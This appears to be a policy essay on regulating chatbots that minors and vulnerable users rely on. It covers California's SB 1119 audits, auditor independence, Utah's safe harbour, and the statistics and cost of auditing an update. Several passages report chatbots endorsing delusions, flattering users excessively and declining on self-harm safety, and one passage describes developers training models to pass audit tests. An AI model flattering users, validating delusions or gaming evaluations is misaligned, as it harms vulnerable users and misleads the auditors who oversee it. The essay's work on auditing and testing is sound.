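A rule that stays valid when the model changes starts with an outcome standard, which sets a result the product must achieve. By contrast, requiring a notice every three hours is a design rule, which a developer can follow without changing the chatbot's replies. An outcome standard might require that a chatbot endorse a clear delusion in fewer than 1% of a specified set of test conversations. The developer repeats the tests at each update, and an independent auditor checks them and the records behind them. Incident reporting lets users and families tell the developer or a regulator about harm, so that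 later tests can cover problems nobody foresaw. Researcher access lets academics test the models or study company data and publish what they find. A conditional safe harbour can reward developers that test.

### California's law

California adopted several of these parts on 10 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the bill, although Raine's parents are suing the company. The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which appears to include ChatGPT.

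From July 2027 a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. An update counts as substantial if it "materially changes" how the chatbot functions or performs. The company must summarise its test results for physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy, and illegal discrimination. It must also describe its methods and, if it used only publicly available tests, explain why. Then it must take and document reasonable measures against the risks it found. An earlier draft required an assessment once a year, but tying assessments to releases suits a product that may change every six weeks much better.

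The law lists fourteen behaviours that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent when chatbots talk with children. They include romantic talk, claims of sentience, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattery "disproportionate to the context". Delusions are not on the list, though an assessment might cover them as a psychological harm. If a child seems about to attempt suicide, the company must notify a linked parent, offer a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both.

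Unless a parent changes the settings, California's law limits children to an hour of chatting at a time and two hours a day, and it bars the chatbot from carrying memories between conversations, except for information needed for the child's safety. OpenAI's safety summaries could therefore protect a 16-year-old in California, but New York's October law, read literally, would block them for users of that age.

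SB 1119 sets no maximum failure rate, so it is only partly an outcome standard. An earlier draft, collected by CalMatters (2026), came closer because it would have required companies to ensure that a chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor. Legislators removed that duty before passing the bill. A company that tests carefully and takes reasonable measures might now comply with the law even if it releases a chatbot that often fails.

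A company can also avoid the assessment and the audit by excluding minors, as Anthropic does, though it must still check ages and publish a description of how it checks them. The audit helps adults like Torres only if a change made for children also helps them.

### Who audits, and against what

Each company that lets children use its chatbot must have an audit by 1 January 2029, or before its first launch if that comes later, and another every two years. At OpenAI's 2025 release pace, about 17 versions would come out between audits. If a company's own assessment shows that a substantially modified chatbot poses a greater risk to children, the company must also have it audited before release.

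Once the audit rules apply, OpenAI would have to bring in an auditor before releasing a model if it found a decline like the one in GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm and the finding concerned children. The auditor would not have to approve the model, though. Because the company's own findings trigger the extra audit, a company that tests less thoroughly is less likely to need one.

Auditors examine a company's internal controls and report whether it set up and followed policies that comply with the law. The report must cover how the company tested its protective measures, but the auditor does not have to repeat those tests. The law entitles auditors to the documents they need but does not expressly mention access to the model.

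Under a companion law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors registered with the state may conduct such audits from 1 January 2029. They may not review their own work, hold a financial interest that would impair their independence, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

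The register may open as late as the day the first audits are due. SB 1119 has its own detailed independence rules, but they apply only if AB 1405 fails to take effect on time. A company that arranges its first audit in 2028 must still use an independent third party, though the law does little to define independence.

The attorney general will receive a summary of each audit and can demand the full report for cause. The public will see only a "high-level summary". Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million, but the number of children affected by a missing audit is hard to determine. Children who suffer actual harm can sue over a faulty crisis protocol or a forbidden behaviour, but not over a missing assessment or audit.

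Companies must also let outsiders report incidents to them, and the attorney general must open a complaints channel by 2028. If a company knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years and, where practicable, tell a parent. Families may need those records in court. SB 1119 does not require the company to report the case to the state.

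### What researchers recommend

William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon, Jared Moore of Stanford and two colleagues make nine recommendations in Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*. Four concern behaviour. Chatbots should not flatter users excessively and should never pose as licensed therapists. They should make clear that they are not sentient and do not form relationships with users, and they should transfer people in crisis to suitable help. The advice about sentience is based on chat logs from harmed users, most of whom believed their chatbot was conscious.

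The other five recommendations concern how chatbots are tested and regulated. The researchers want governments to fund thorough tests that draw on clinical expertise, name trusted independent evaluators, and treat therapy products separately from general-purpose models. Developers would have to report their test results and safety protocols, and give outside auditors access to their models. California has adopted much of the advice on how chatbots should behave with minors, but SB 1119 doesn't fund tests or guarantee access to models.

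*SB 1119* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes two provisions that were left out of the final law: annual audits under rules written by the attorney general, and a process for giving qualified researchers anonymised audit data. The committee also quotes a December 2025 letter in which 42 attorneys general asked AI companies to let academics test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval. The final law does not require that either.

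### Protection for developers that test

In 2025, Utah passed H.B. 452, which gives suppliers of mental health chatbots a defence against certain legal claims if they write a safety policy, file it with the state, keep the required records and follow the policy. The law covers generative AI chatbots that a supplier presents, or a reasonable person would see, as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. The safety policy must explain how licensed therapists help develop the chatbot, how the supplier responds to users in acute danger, and how it tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards. The tests should ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional.

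Because the defence depends on continued testing, it can remain valid when the model changes. But the supplier may conduct the reviews itself, so the defence lacks the outside test that would make a safe harbour trustworthy. It would also rarely apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell as therapy.

California gives developers less protection. Under another new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate expert auditors whom AI developers may choose to hire. If someone later sues, the fact that an audit took place will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A careful developer can show the audit to a jury, and the family can still argue that the chatbot was dangerous. The law doesn't shield developers completely, but it gives them little certainty about how much their testing will help in court.

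### An audit of one update

Suppose that a chatbot fails in 1% of test conversations with teenagers who hint at self-harm, and an auditor wants to know whether an update has raised the rate to 2%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of conversations needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. With these rates,

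n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

Testing both versions therefore takes about 4,600 conversations. In each, one model plays the teenager for 20 turns, the chatbot answers and another model grades the answers. If a turn takes 15 seconds, a conversation lasts five minutes, and a computer running 100 at once finishes them all in about four hours.

The three models have to reread the growing conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 400 tokens (words or parts of words), they read about 250,000 tokens per conversation and write about 10,000. At assumed prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, a conversation costs 90 cents.

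| Change in failure rate to detect | Conversations per version | Cost for both versions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | $4,100 | 4 hours |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | $13,900 | 13 hours |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | $42,300 | 39 hours |

Clinicians' time costs more than computing. Having two clinicians read each of the 500 conversations, at ten minutes per reading and $150 an hour, adds $25,000. Ten clinicians could split the work and finish in just over two working days. The whole audit would then cost about $30,000 and take perhaps a week, so testing, unlike approval, can keep up with releases six weeks apart. Writing good test conversations would take much longer, but the auditor could reuse many of them.

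If an audit tests for ten harms, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Reducing the chance on each test to 0.5% lowers the overall chance to about 5%, but requires about 3,900 conversations per version for each harm. Computing would then cost about $70,000 and take just under three days.

The developer can't be the only one who decides how many conversations to test. With 500 per version, a test would detect a doubling of the failure rate from 1% to 2% about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the developer could truthfully report that it had found no significant increase, and under California's law it might avoid the extra audit. Small increases can also add up. If four updates in a row each raised the failure rate by 20%, the rate would double, but a test with 2,300 conversations would usually miss each increase.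 Auditors should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed older one.

### Errors, secrets and disagreements

The calculation assumes that the model grading the conversations makes no mistakes. If it instead catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good conversations, true failure rates of 1% and 2% would appear as 2.9% and 3.8%. The smaller gap raises the number of conversations needed to about 6,500 per version, which is still affordable. A grader that is more lenient towards the new version is a worse problem, because running more conversations won't remove the bias. Auditors could check for this bias by mixing in replies from both versions that clinicians have already judged.

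Developers may also train their models to pass the test. An auditor can limit this by keeping some conversations secret and replacing them after each use, since the developer may see them once they reach its servers. New incident reports would supply material for the replacements. If a chatbot failed 1% of the published conversations and 6% of equally hard secret ones, the lower rate would probably reflect training on the test rather than safer behavior in general.

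Replies are harder to test when clinicians disagree about them, as OpenAI's often did. A legal standard could begin with replies that almost any clinician would reject, such as telling a man that he can fly. For less obvious cases, three clinicians could vote. If each wrongly rejected 15% of acceptable replies, independently of the others, a majority would reject only about 6%. Voting reduces careless mistakes, but it can't settle real differences of professional opinion, so the law should leave developers some freedom there.

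### Who pays and who writes the standard

TechNet, a technology trade group, told California legislators that outside audits are expensive, expose confidential information and do not necessarily make products safer than good internal testing. The last point is fair if an audit only checks paperwork. But OpenAI's internal checks missed the sycophancy of April 2025, and an outsider who tested for it might have found it.

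An auditor also has a reason to please the company that hires it. AB 1405 forbids some conflicts of interest and lets people report misconduct, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only requires an individual to wait until the audit is over. The state could make auditors less dependent on their clients by collecting fees from companies and assigning the auditors itself.

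The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that assessments and audits would be disproportionately expensive for small firms. Legislators responded by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. That probably exempts Character.AI and Replika, which did much worse than ChatGPT and Claude in the Singapore tests. An exemption based on the number of children who use a product would fit the risk better. Publicly funded tests, which Agnew and colleagues recommend, would also help, because a small firm could run the simplest comparison above for about $4,000 in computing.

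A law can keep a definition after evidence has weakened the theory behind it. The July draft of SB 1119 defined sycophancy as validating a user's wishes "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that extra flattery made people more likely to return, so a chatbot could have flattered users harmfully without meeting that definition. The final wording is vaguer, but it doesn't depend on why the chatbot flatters.

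Legislators could reduce this risk by writing the required result into the statute and letting an agency update the tests. California moved away from that approach when it dropped the attorney general's power to write audit rules. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed amendments to SB 813 that removed a proposed state commission and state-written safety standards. Auditors must instead follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, which may give AI companies considerable influence over the tests they face. Levy reports that, according to policy analyst Justine Gluck, other states could copy California's or New York's approach when their legislatures return in 2027. Any flaws in these laws may therefore spread before the first audits reveal them.
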